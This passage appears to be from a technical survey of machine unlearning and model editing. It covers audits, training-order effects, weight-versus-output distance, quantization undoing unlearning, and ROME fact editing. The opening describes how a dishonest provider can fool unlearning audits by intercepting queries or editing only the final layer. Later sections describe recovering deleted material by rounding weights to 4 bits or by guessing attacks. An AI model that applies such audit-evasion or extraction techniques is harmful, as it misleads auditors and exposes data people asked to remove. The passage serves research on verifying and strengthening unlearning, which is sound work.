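Many auditors only query the model for signs that it still remembers the deleted examples. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a dishonest provider can pass such tests while leaving the model's internal processing of those examples intact. The provider can alter only the final layer, or intercept queries about the deleted examples and return substitute answers. These deceptions succeeded about 97% of the time.

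Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal activity before and after the supposed unlearning. If it has changed more for the deleted examples than for similar retained ones, the audit accepts the provider's claim of unlearning. The audit gave the right verdict in 98.9% of cases when the request covered a whole class of images, and 94.9% when it covered individual images. The auditor needs to run both versions of the model with access to their internal activity, and has to trust that the provider hands over the version it uses. The audit also measures only whether something specific to the deleted examples changed, and a model can change a lot without coming to resemble a retrained one.

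In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) instead audit the procedure by running it many times. In each run, the auditor picks half of a set of candidate batches at random, trains a model on those and the retain set, then applies the removal procedure to the chosen batches. A program examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches were removed. With six candidates there are 20 ways to choose three, and a model retrained without any of them contains no information about the choice, so a guess based on it is right 5% of the time. If the procedure meets the certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a guess based on the unlearned model can be right at most 5% × e^0.1, or about 5.5%, of the time. If the program were right half the time over enough runs, that would show that e^ε is at least 10, so ε is at least 2.3.

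Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this argument to test several methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Fine-tuning on the retain set, a common method with no certificate, had an ε of at least 81.5. The highest lower bound, 142.5, came from a method whose certificate covers only bowl-shaped losses, which they had applied to a deep network. At values this high the guarantee is worthless. The certified method of Koloskova and colleagues passed, with a lower bound of about zero.

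An audit like this can refute a claim but cannot confirm one, because a low bound may only mean that the guessing program was poor. The bound for the method of Koloskova and colleagues was still about zero when the auditors loosened its certificate to ε = 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. The auditors also needed 100 test runs for this method, besides the runs that calibrated the guessing program, and that would take too much computation for a large language model. Since the auditors carry out the procedure themselves, the audit doesn't show whether a particular company followed it.

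Auditing a single finished model is cheaper but also has limits. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats each inspection as a statistical test whose power depends on ε and δ. A regulator can pay for more inspections, but repeated tests of the same model may produce the same errors.

To avoid this difficulty, Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, propose a criterion that an auditor can check using only the released model and the original data. Roughly, the model's outputs should reveal almost nothing about whether its inputs came from the retain set alone or from a mixture of the retain and forget sets. They prove that a retrained model also meets this criterion, unless its outputs change abruptly with small changes in its input.

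### The order of training affects the result

Even if the company is honest and the audit is perfect, unlearning may be unable to reproduce the retrained model's behaviour. Two language models that go through the same training stages in a different order end up with different weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects "local" unlearning methods, which use only gradients on the forget set. Developers like these methods because going back over a language model's retain set takes a lot of compute. The simplest is gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that increases the error on the forget set.

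Their theorem concerns linear regression with plenty of spare weights. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, with a penalty for straying from the weights it had after A. Another trains on B and then on A. Both models then go through the same gradient ascent on a forget set of k examples, whose features form the rows of a matrix X. If the weights of the two models initially differ by Δ₀, then after t steps of size η they differ by

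Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix. The step multiplies any difference along the features of the forget set by a factor greater than 1, and leaves differences in all other directions as they were. Yu and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between the two models' predictions on a test set eventually exceeds c(1 + ρ)²ᵗ, for some positive constants c and ρ. Since the gap grows exponentially, no single retrained model can stay close to both.

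Suppose the forget set contains one example with a single nonzero feature, equal to 1, and the step size is 0.05. Each step multiplies the difference between the two models' weights on that feature by 1.1. If the models start 0.01 apart, they are 1.17 apart after 50 steps, so no retrained model can be within 0.5 of both.

Giving each model its own target, retrained with the stages in the same order, doesn't solve the problem in the long run. The two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating, so at least one model must move away from its target. A better reply to the theorem is that developers don't run gradient ascent for long. It increases the error without limit, and would eventually ruin even a single model. The theorem gives a number of steps after which failure is certain, but it doesn't exclude a good stopping point before that.

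The experiments are therefore more informative about real models. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets. Three covered instruction-following, facts about fictitious authors and school mathematics, always in that order. The fourth contained refusals of unsafe requests, and it came first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusal data with one of three local methods. Without the refusal stage, the training order is the same in every case, so all four versions of a model share one retrained target.

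The four versions nevertheless responded differently to the same unlearning. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the change in accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between versions of the two largest models. For the Llama model with 13 billion weights, gradient ascent produced a spread of 24 points. The versions may have started from different scores, so this doesn't show exactly how far apart they ended up. But in two smaller Llama models, versions that started with almost identical predictions also diverged within a few steps.

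Recently learned data was usually the hardest to remove. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals faded most slowly when the model had learned them last. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of the same undesired answers, in six different training orders, and then unlearned one phrasing. The other phrasing survived in four of the six orders, so the order also affected how thoroughly the model forgot the answers.

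Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method cannot match the retrained model if it uses only the forget set and works without knowledge of the model's training history. They exclude methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletions during training or come with a certificate. Their results therefore count against the low-compute methods that developers most often use on language models, rather than against using the retrained model as a standard. They didn't compare the unlearned models with a retrained one, so their experiments show that training history matters but not how far each unlearned model was from the retrained model it was meant to match.

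### When the retrained model misbehaves

A company could match the retrained model perfectly and still disappoint the person who asked for the removal. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, asked the image generator CommonCanvas-XL-C for pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants. The model produced them, although its developers had trained it only on openly licensed images and, according to Alkhatib and colleagues, its training data contained no images of the character. (An openly licensed photograph could still show a SpongeBob toy in the background, so the example depends on how thoroughly someone checked the data.) If the character's owner complained, there would be no forget set to remove.

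Text models can also reconstruct material they were not trained on. Alkhatib and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels could still infer a lot about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data would not make it impossible for a model to draw him, because generative models are useful for going beyond their training examples. For this reason, the paper puts "gold standard", the usual description of retraining, in quotation marks.

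Alkhatib and colleagues offer a further, less convincing example from image classification. They retrained an ImageNet classifier without the forget set, and its accuracy on those images fell from 84% to 33%. They then had both models return a set of possible labels for each image, using a method designed to include the right label 95% of the time. The retrained model's sets contained the right label almost as often as the original's. But a model with less certain predictions usually returns larger sets, and a large enough set will contain the right label regardless of what the model has learned.

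### What should count as unlearning

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that developers should stop aiming for the retrained model and instead guarantee limits on outputs. For example, a developer could guarantee that a deployed system reveals a user's private information at most 1% of the time. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about them to one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts.

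Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. They accept that such a model can misbehave but don't count this against the definition. If a fact in the forget set also appears in the retain set, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to state it. A developer who wants the model to withhold that fact anyway is making a policy decision about outputs, which should have another name, such as suppression. Yoon and colleagues would accept a qualified term like "behaviour unlearning" if its users state the guarantee and the baseline. Where retraining costs too much, they suggest comparing with an openly stated substitute, such as the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training.

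In their best example, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Limiting the model's outputs would not remove this improvement. The model could refuse every question in the stolen dataset, and so pass a test on those questions, while keeping the skill. Comparing it with a retrained model would reveal the remaining skill, provided the retrained model lacks it.

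Bogen and colleagues keep both aims but separate them into removal, which concerns the influence of particular training data, and suppression, which concerns what a model produces. Removal works on identifiable items in a dataset, so it cannot target a concept like "Spiderman", which a model may derive from many sources. Suppression can target the concept but will be imperfect, since no filter can account for everything people will do with an output. The law may also require one without the other. A request to delete personal data under the European Union's data protection law might have nothing to do with outputs. If a training set contains illegal images of child abuse, removal may be necessary but not sufficient.

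This separation seems the most useful of the three proposals, because people ask for unlearning for different reasons. The photo company's customer has withdrawn permission to use her pictures, and the company may still be using them even if the model behaves well. A bank's customer wants his balance kept private and doesn't care which dataset it came from. Alkhatib and colleagues partly concede this. They acknowledge that data protection law mainly concerns data processing, and would keep research on weights as a complement to limits on outputs.

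The two aims also differ in whom they protect against. Alkhatib and colleagues allow developers to meet an output limit by any means, including a filter, which anyone with the weights can leave out. They also admit that the usual statistical guarantees assume that real queries resemble the sample used to set the limit, which may not hold when an attacker probes for the forgotten material. Requiring a model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one avoids both weaknesses, but it protects only as well as the retrained model does.

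Alkhatib and colleagues deny that indistinguishability guarantees anything about outputs, but they confuse it with a small distance between weights. They describe it as moving the unlearned weights as close as possible to the retrained ones, and then cite cases where a small change in weights causes a large change in outputs. Those cases show that a small weight distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour without further assumptions about the network, but indistinguishability does carry over to outputs, by the post-processing rule. They also show that one certified model and one retrained model relied on different parts of a deleted image, but a difference between two individual models doesn't refute a certificate, as with the altered images of Hsu and colleagues. Alkhatib and colleagues' SpongeBob example is still a good objection, because a certificate carries over the retrained model's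 bad behaviour along with the good.

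## How far apart two sets of weights are, and what that says about outputs

Certified removal compares distributions of weights, but researchers often report a simpler measure, the distance between the weights of two particular models. This is usually the Euclidean norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Dividing it by the Euclidean norm of the original weights gives a relative distance.

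Without its constant, the toy model is f(x) = abx, and the weights (2, 3) give 6x. Changing the weights to (20, 0.3) moves them a distance of √(18² + 2.7²), or about 18, but changes no output, since 20 × 0.3 is also 6. Changing them from (2, 3) to (2, 3.1) moves them only 0.1, but the function becomes 6.2x, so every nonzero output changes by 3.3%.

### Moves that change no output

The move to (20, 0.3) is a function-preserving change, and real networks allow a huge number of them. In many networks, each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output 10 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect exactly. This works for any ReLU neuron and any positive factor.

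Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, also rearranges the weights in the file without changing the sums in the next layer. The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in 1,000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of reordering to show that two models with identical outputs can be far apart in weights.

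A large weight distance is therefore poor evidence that two models behave differently, especially when they come from separate training runs, because similar neurons may end up in different positions. The distance means more when one model is an edited or fine-tuned copy of the other, since ordinary training does not tend to reorder neurons. Changes that preserve a model's outputs can still matter to someone who has the weights, because rescaling them alters how fast the model learns during fine-tuning.

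### When close weights give close outputs

For a fixed input x, the outputs of two models are close if their weights are close and the output is a Lipschitz function of the weights. This means that some constant K, the Lipschitz constant, satisfies

|f_θ′(x) − f_θ(x)| ≤ K × ‖θ′ − θ‖

for all the weights θ and θ′ under consideration. In the toy model, K is about |x|√(a² + b²) for weights near (a, b). Near (2, 3) and at x = 1 this is about 3.6, so a move of 0.1 can change the output by at most about 0.37. (The move to (2, 3.1) changes it by 0.2.) Near (20, 0.3), K is about 20, and raising b by 0.1 moves the output from 6 to 8. The two models have identical outputs, but the same small edit does ten times as much to one as to the other.

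Alkhatib and colleagues use this toy model to argue that a tiny change in weights can produce an arbitrarily large change in outputs. This is true if a or x can be arbitrarily large. But for a given model and a bounded set of inputs, the change in output shrinks to zero as the distance between the weights does. Thudi, Deza and colleagues show this for any finite dataset, because each input has its own local constant and the largest of them works for the whole set. Their argument doesn't give the value of that constant or cover inputs outside the dataset.

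Many behaviour-level claims are also about decisions, which can flip after a tiny change in probability. This could happen to a classifier that gives "cat" 50.1% and "dog" 49.9%, and a chatbot may be just as close to switching between refusing and complying. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, prove that if every measure of behaviour is Lipschitz near the retrained weights, the gap in behaviour between an unlearned and a retrained model is at most a constant times the distance between their weights. They point out that accuracy is not globally Lipschitz, so developers still have to test the unlearned model's behaviour directly.

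### A bound built up layer by layer

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, derive a bound from the relative change in each layer. For the toy model it is

relative change in output ≤ (1 + |Δa|/|a|)(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1

where Δa and Δb are the changes in the two weights. For the move from (2, 3) to (2, 3.1) the right-hand side is 3.3%, which is exactly the change that occurs. For the move to (20, 0.3) it is 10 × 1.9 − 1 = 18, or 1,800%, although no output changes.

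Their theorem extends this to a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function. With L layers,

relative change in output ≤ (βκ²/α)^L × [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_L) − 1]

where r₁ is the relative weight change in the first layer, r₂ in the second, and so on. The numbers α and β are the least and the most that the fixed function can stretch its input. A weight matrix also stretches some inputs more than others, and κ is a limit on the ratio between the largest and the smallest stretch. It has to hold for the original matrices, the altered ones and the changes between them.

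If every layer changes by 1%, the part in square brackets is a reasonable 2% for two layers and 17% for sixteen. But even if α equals β and κ is only 2, the factor in front multiplies the bound by 4 for every layer, or by about 4.3 billion over sixteen layers. The theorem then guarantees only that the output changes by less than about 740 million times its original size. In trained networks κ is often far larger than 2, and no finite κ exists if a matrix turns some nonzero inputs into zero. ReLU and the attention layers of language models also don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions.

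Bernstein and colleagues also tested real networks with 2 and 16 layers on handwritten digits. At ten points in training, they shifted the weights of every layer along the gradient by a chosen relative amount. In the deep network, the loss and the gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the shift, while the shallow network degraded much more mildly. This is good evidence that deep networks can be fragile, though the loss is especially sensitive to shifts along the gradient. Alkhatib and colleagues cite the theorem for the same conclusion, but it only puts an upper bound on how much the outputs can change, and a loose upper bound is not evidence that they change much.

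A better choice of distance removes some of the looseness. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) measures distance using the products of weights along paths from input to output. The toy model has a single path, with the product ab, so the move to (20, 0.3) has length zero and the move to (2, 3.1) has length 0.2. The resulting bound is tighter than earlier ones and covers many modern image networks, including ResNets.

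### Small changes to five image classifiers

Alkhatib and colleagues tested how much a small weight distance guarantees about a network's outputs. In five trained image classifiers, they flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer only. For each classifier, they tried ten probabilities of flipping a weight and reported the run with the largest relative weight change up to 2%. They compared the altered network with the original on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

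| Classifier | Chance of flipping each first-layer weight | Relative change, whole network | Relative change, first layer (approx.) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.31% | 28% | 19.5 | 34.1% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 20% | 1.72% | 89% | 71.4 | 94.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 15% | 1.99% | 77% | 11.9 | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50% | 1.56% | 141% | 81.9 | 99.1% |
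| EffNet-B0 | 5% | 1.81% | 45% | 15.3 | 30.4% |

These results rule out any general guarantee that a 2% change in weights will have little effect on outputs. But the changes were small only as a share of the whole network. Flipping a weight's sign moves it by twice its own size, so flipping a random share p of a layer's weights changes that layer by about 2√p relative to its length. The first-layer figures in the table, which run from 28% to 141%, come from this formula. In ConvNeXt-T, where half the signs flipped, the new first layer was about as far from the old one as an unrelated random layer of the same length would be. Every later layer depends on the first, so it is not surprising that the network stopped working. These edits would count as large under the bound of Bernstein and colleagues, because it measures each layer separately.

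A second test avoids this objection by spreading the change over the whole network. Alkhatib and colleagues added random noise to all the weights and reported the lowest noise level on their list that reduced accuracy by at least ten points. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.2% to 31.7%, and 0.002 cut RepVGG-A2's from 77.0% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T lost about half their accuracy at 0.01. Individual weights are small, so a standard deviation of 0.001 may not be a small relative change, and Alkhatib and colleagues don't report the relative distance for this test. But the same absolute amount of noise can ruin one network and lower another's accuracy by less than ten points.

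### Rounding can bring back what a model had forgotten

Unlearning methods for language models usually aim to change the weights as little as possible, to preserve everything the model is supposed to keep. But quantization, which many people use to run large models on modest hardware, can undo such small changes because it rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded unlearned models to 4 bits per weight, and much of the supposedly forgotten material came back.

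The size of the rounding step explains why. Suppose the largest weight in a block has size 200. With 4 bits, the allowed values are 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 8, both versions round to 0 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, the values are about 1.56 apart, so 5 becomes 4.7, 8 becomes 7.8 and most of the edit survives. A change smaller than the step can still survive if it crosses a rounding boundary, as a move from 12 to 13 does with 4 bits, so Zhang and colleagues are slightly too strict when they write that a change must exceed the step. For a weight at a random position, the chance of crossing a boundary is roughly the size of the edit divided by the step, so an edit of 3 with a step of 25 has about a 12% chance of surviving.

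One of their tests used a model trained on the Harry Potter novels. They applied gradient ascent on the novels, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. They then gave each model the start of a passage from the novels and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the original text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
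| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Rounding restored the unlearned model's memory of the novels almost to the level of the rounded original, but had no such effect on the retrained model. The unlearned model's score on questions about the retain set also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3, compared with 50.5 for the rounded original. Both changes are what one would expect if rounding had undone the edits. Across the methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal remained at full precision, and 83% remained at 4 bits. More elaborate rounding methods gave similar results on news articles. When gradient ascent was used without a constraint to preserve other abilities, rounding did not bring the knowledge back, but only because the training had left the model unusable.

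The effect of a change to the weights depends on its direction as well as its length. When unlearning edits are much smaller than the rounding step, rounding moves the weights further than unlearning did, yet the original model still recites most of the novels after rounding. The small unlearning edits had a large effect on recitation because training optimized their direction to reduce it.

The failure matters most for models whose weights are public. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) observes that rounding requires no special prompts, further training or access to the developer's training process. An attacker with only API access cannot round the model, but may benefit if the provider tests unlearning at full precision and then serves a 4-bit version to save memory.

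Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. In the Harry Potter example, this reduced the score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4. However, when combined with another method, it also lowered a measure of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2 before any rounding. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) also makes large changes to a limited set of weights. Rounding to 4 bits weakened its unlearning only marginally on Llama2-7B, did not weaken it on Gemma-7B, and strengthened it on Qwen2-7B. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts how many edited weights round to a different value after unlearning, and finds that more edits survive when the method concentrates them in selected layers.

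Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation of the failure in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning stops in a narrow region of weight space where the model seems to have forgotten, and that rounding the weights moves the model out of that region. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. The two explanations are compatible, but the improvement on the retain set fits Zhang and colleagues' account better, since a random change to the weights would not normally make a model better at other things.

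Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news benchmark, for four methods that try to preserve other abilities, this reduced the 4-bit models' scores on questions about the forgotten articles from 50–54 to 28–34. The retrained model scores 36 at 4 bits, so the forgetting is about as thorough as it should be. But scores on retained articles fell to 32–39, below the retrained model's 46.5. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports a milder recovery for its own method, whose knowledge score after rounding to 4 bits rose by 9 points to 29 on the news articles and fell by 5 points on the Harry Potter novels. Rounding is therefore a serious test, but some newer methods largely pass it. Researchers have also used distance from the original weights to predict relearning,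 which is a harder test because the attacker trains the model.

### Weight change and output change as predictors

Weight distance may guarantee little about outputs, and the evidence that it is useful even as a rough guide is mixed at best. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues trained 27 sets of image classifiers under different settings, each with an original, an unlearned and a retrained model. They compared the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights with an estimate of how confidently an attacker could tell that the deleted example had been in the training data. The correlation was −0.29 on one image dataset and −0.02 on another, so a smaller distance did not go with a lower privacy risk.

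Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, removed a class of handwritten digits from small networks by several methods. Models at a similar distance from the retrained weights could give very different outputs on the removed digits. For linear regression, they show that the gap in outputs depends on how distinctive the removed examples are and how much they overlap with the retained ones, which a single distance does not measure.

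The most direct comparison of weight change with output change comes from research on accidental forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model will forget. Their main candidate was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model gives two answers probabilities of 50% each and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over inputs from the new task, so they needed no data from the old tasks.

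The researchers trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the accuracy it lost on the clothing. For each candidate predictor of forgetting, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| What they measured | R² |
|---|---|
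| KL divergence from original to fine-tuned outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, counting weights that matter to the old task more heavily | 0.58 |
| Weight change, by the most it can stretch an input (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

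KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than any measure of weight change tested, but Euclidean distance between outputs did slightly worse than two of the weight measures. The comparison did not include plain Euclidean distance between weights. To go beyond correlation, Shenfeld and colleagues chose training labels that kept the KL divergence as low as possible while still being correct. The network trained on these labels forgot less than any other.

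In language models with 3 billion weights, the fit for KL divergence dropped to 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues report no comparable figures for weight change. Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of other skills (an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderately positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six models in each comparison. Output divergence on one task is therefore an uncertain predictor of behaviour on others, although it predicted far better than weight change in the small network.

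Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, causes less forgetting than training on fixed examples. The explanation was that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights, as other researchers had observed. They found that this pattern came from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, in which very small updates are lost to rounding. When they repeated the training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. If a developer reports that fine-tuning left most of a model's weights untouched, the number format may therefore be more responsible than the training.

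## Editing a single fact in a language model

A developer may want to change just one fact in a language model, such as the city where a company has its head office. Researchers who design such edits usually want them to be "local". This can mean that the edit changes only a few weights, which is a parameter-level claim, or that the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same, which is a behaviour-level claim.

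The number of parameters an edit changes doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour changes. In a ReLU network, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, can change nearly all of the weights without changing any output. But if a model has a bias for each token it can produce, raising just one of those biases far enough makes the model produce that token in reply to every prompt.

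### A layer as a store of keys and values

Much of the work on editing builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that writes one new fact into one weight matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part contains two matrices. The first helps turn the token's current representation into a list of numbers called the key, k. The second, W, multiplies the key to give a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the representation. Meng and colleagues propose that when the model reads the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value carries facts about it, including that it is in Seattle.

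"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. This method runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then runs it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" much less likely. It then restores one internal state at a time to its value from the first run and measures how much of the lost probability comes back. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the results for 1,000 facts pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the subject's last token.

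To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps.

1. It finds the key k* by running the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averaging the keys at the last token.
2. It finds a value v* by gradient descent on the value itself, leaving the weights alone, until inserting v* as the layer's output makes "Paris" the likely answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
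3. It replaces W with a matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk* = v* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the new value and the old one. C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of keys, which Meng and colleagues took from Wikipedia text, and it shows which directions are common among the keys. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, as required.

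In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10 million entries, which is less than 1% of the model's weights. The update can change all of them, but it is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it can be described with 8,000 numbers.

### What the edit does to other keys

Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the layer uses the three keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). C then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The edit should change the value of the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (2, 2), a gap of (0, 2).

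Here C⁻¹k* is (2/3, −1/3) and its dot product with k* is 2/3, so Λ is (0, 3). The update has rows (0, 0) and (2, −1), so Ŵ has rows (2, 0) and (2, 2).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 4) |
| (1, 2), not in the sample | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |

The edit succeeds, but it also moves both of the other keys in the sample. In general, the value of a key k moves by the gap multiplied by

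s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

which is −½ for (0, 1) and ½ for (1, 1). A simpler edit that changed only the first column of W would leave (0, 1) alone but move (1, 1) by the whole gap. The squared changes to the other two keys would then add up to 4, compared with 2 for ROME. The formula minimises the total disturbance but cannot remove it, and only keys with s = 0, such as (1, 2), keep their values exactly.

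A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so most keys can have a small s. But every token of every prompt passes through the edited matrix, so the edit can affect any output.

### Scoring the side effects

To measure these effects, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to write into a model. One edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is based on prompts about similar subjects for whom the old answer is true, such as other physicists, and is the share of these for which the old answer still has the higher probability.

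| Model and edit | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |

ROME and the fine-tuning baseline both changed a single layer, yet their neighbourhood scores differed by almost 70 points in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Knowing that an edit is confined to one layer is therefore very little help in predicting its side effects. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move had a neighbourhood score of 78.6 in GPT-J, about the same as ROME's, but scored only 47.9 on paraphrases.

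The neighbourhood score is also lenient, because it compares only two answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, wrote 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once across several layers. The usual score fell only from 89.3 to 87.7, but the edited model's most likely next token after an unrelated question matched the original's only 76.8% of the time. On ZsRE, another common dataset, they matched 43.6% of the time, while the usual accuracy score rose.

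Some of these differences are harmless. For example, a model may begin its answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts". Requiring the exact expected answer doesn't solve the problem, because even the unedited model gave it only 21% of the time on the first dataset. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the edited model with the original, much as unlearning research compares a model with a retrained one.

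### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as support for the view that facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this view in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and then edited the facts at nine layers.

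The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain within most layers. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. When they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

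Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. They edited a model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. The best edit to 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the layers, but the best edits to 16 random heads often did too. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, editing a single head was enough to get this result in five cases.

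A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights had stored the fact. This matters when the goal is deletion, because an edit that only overrides a fact may leave it stored elsewhere in the model.

### Recovering deleted facts

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether such traces remain. They used ROME to make GPT-J reply "dummy" to questions it had answered correctly, then tried to recover the original answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was among 20 guesses, because an attacker may be able to check several guesses, as with a password.

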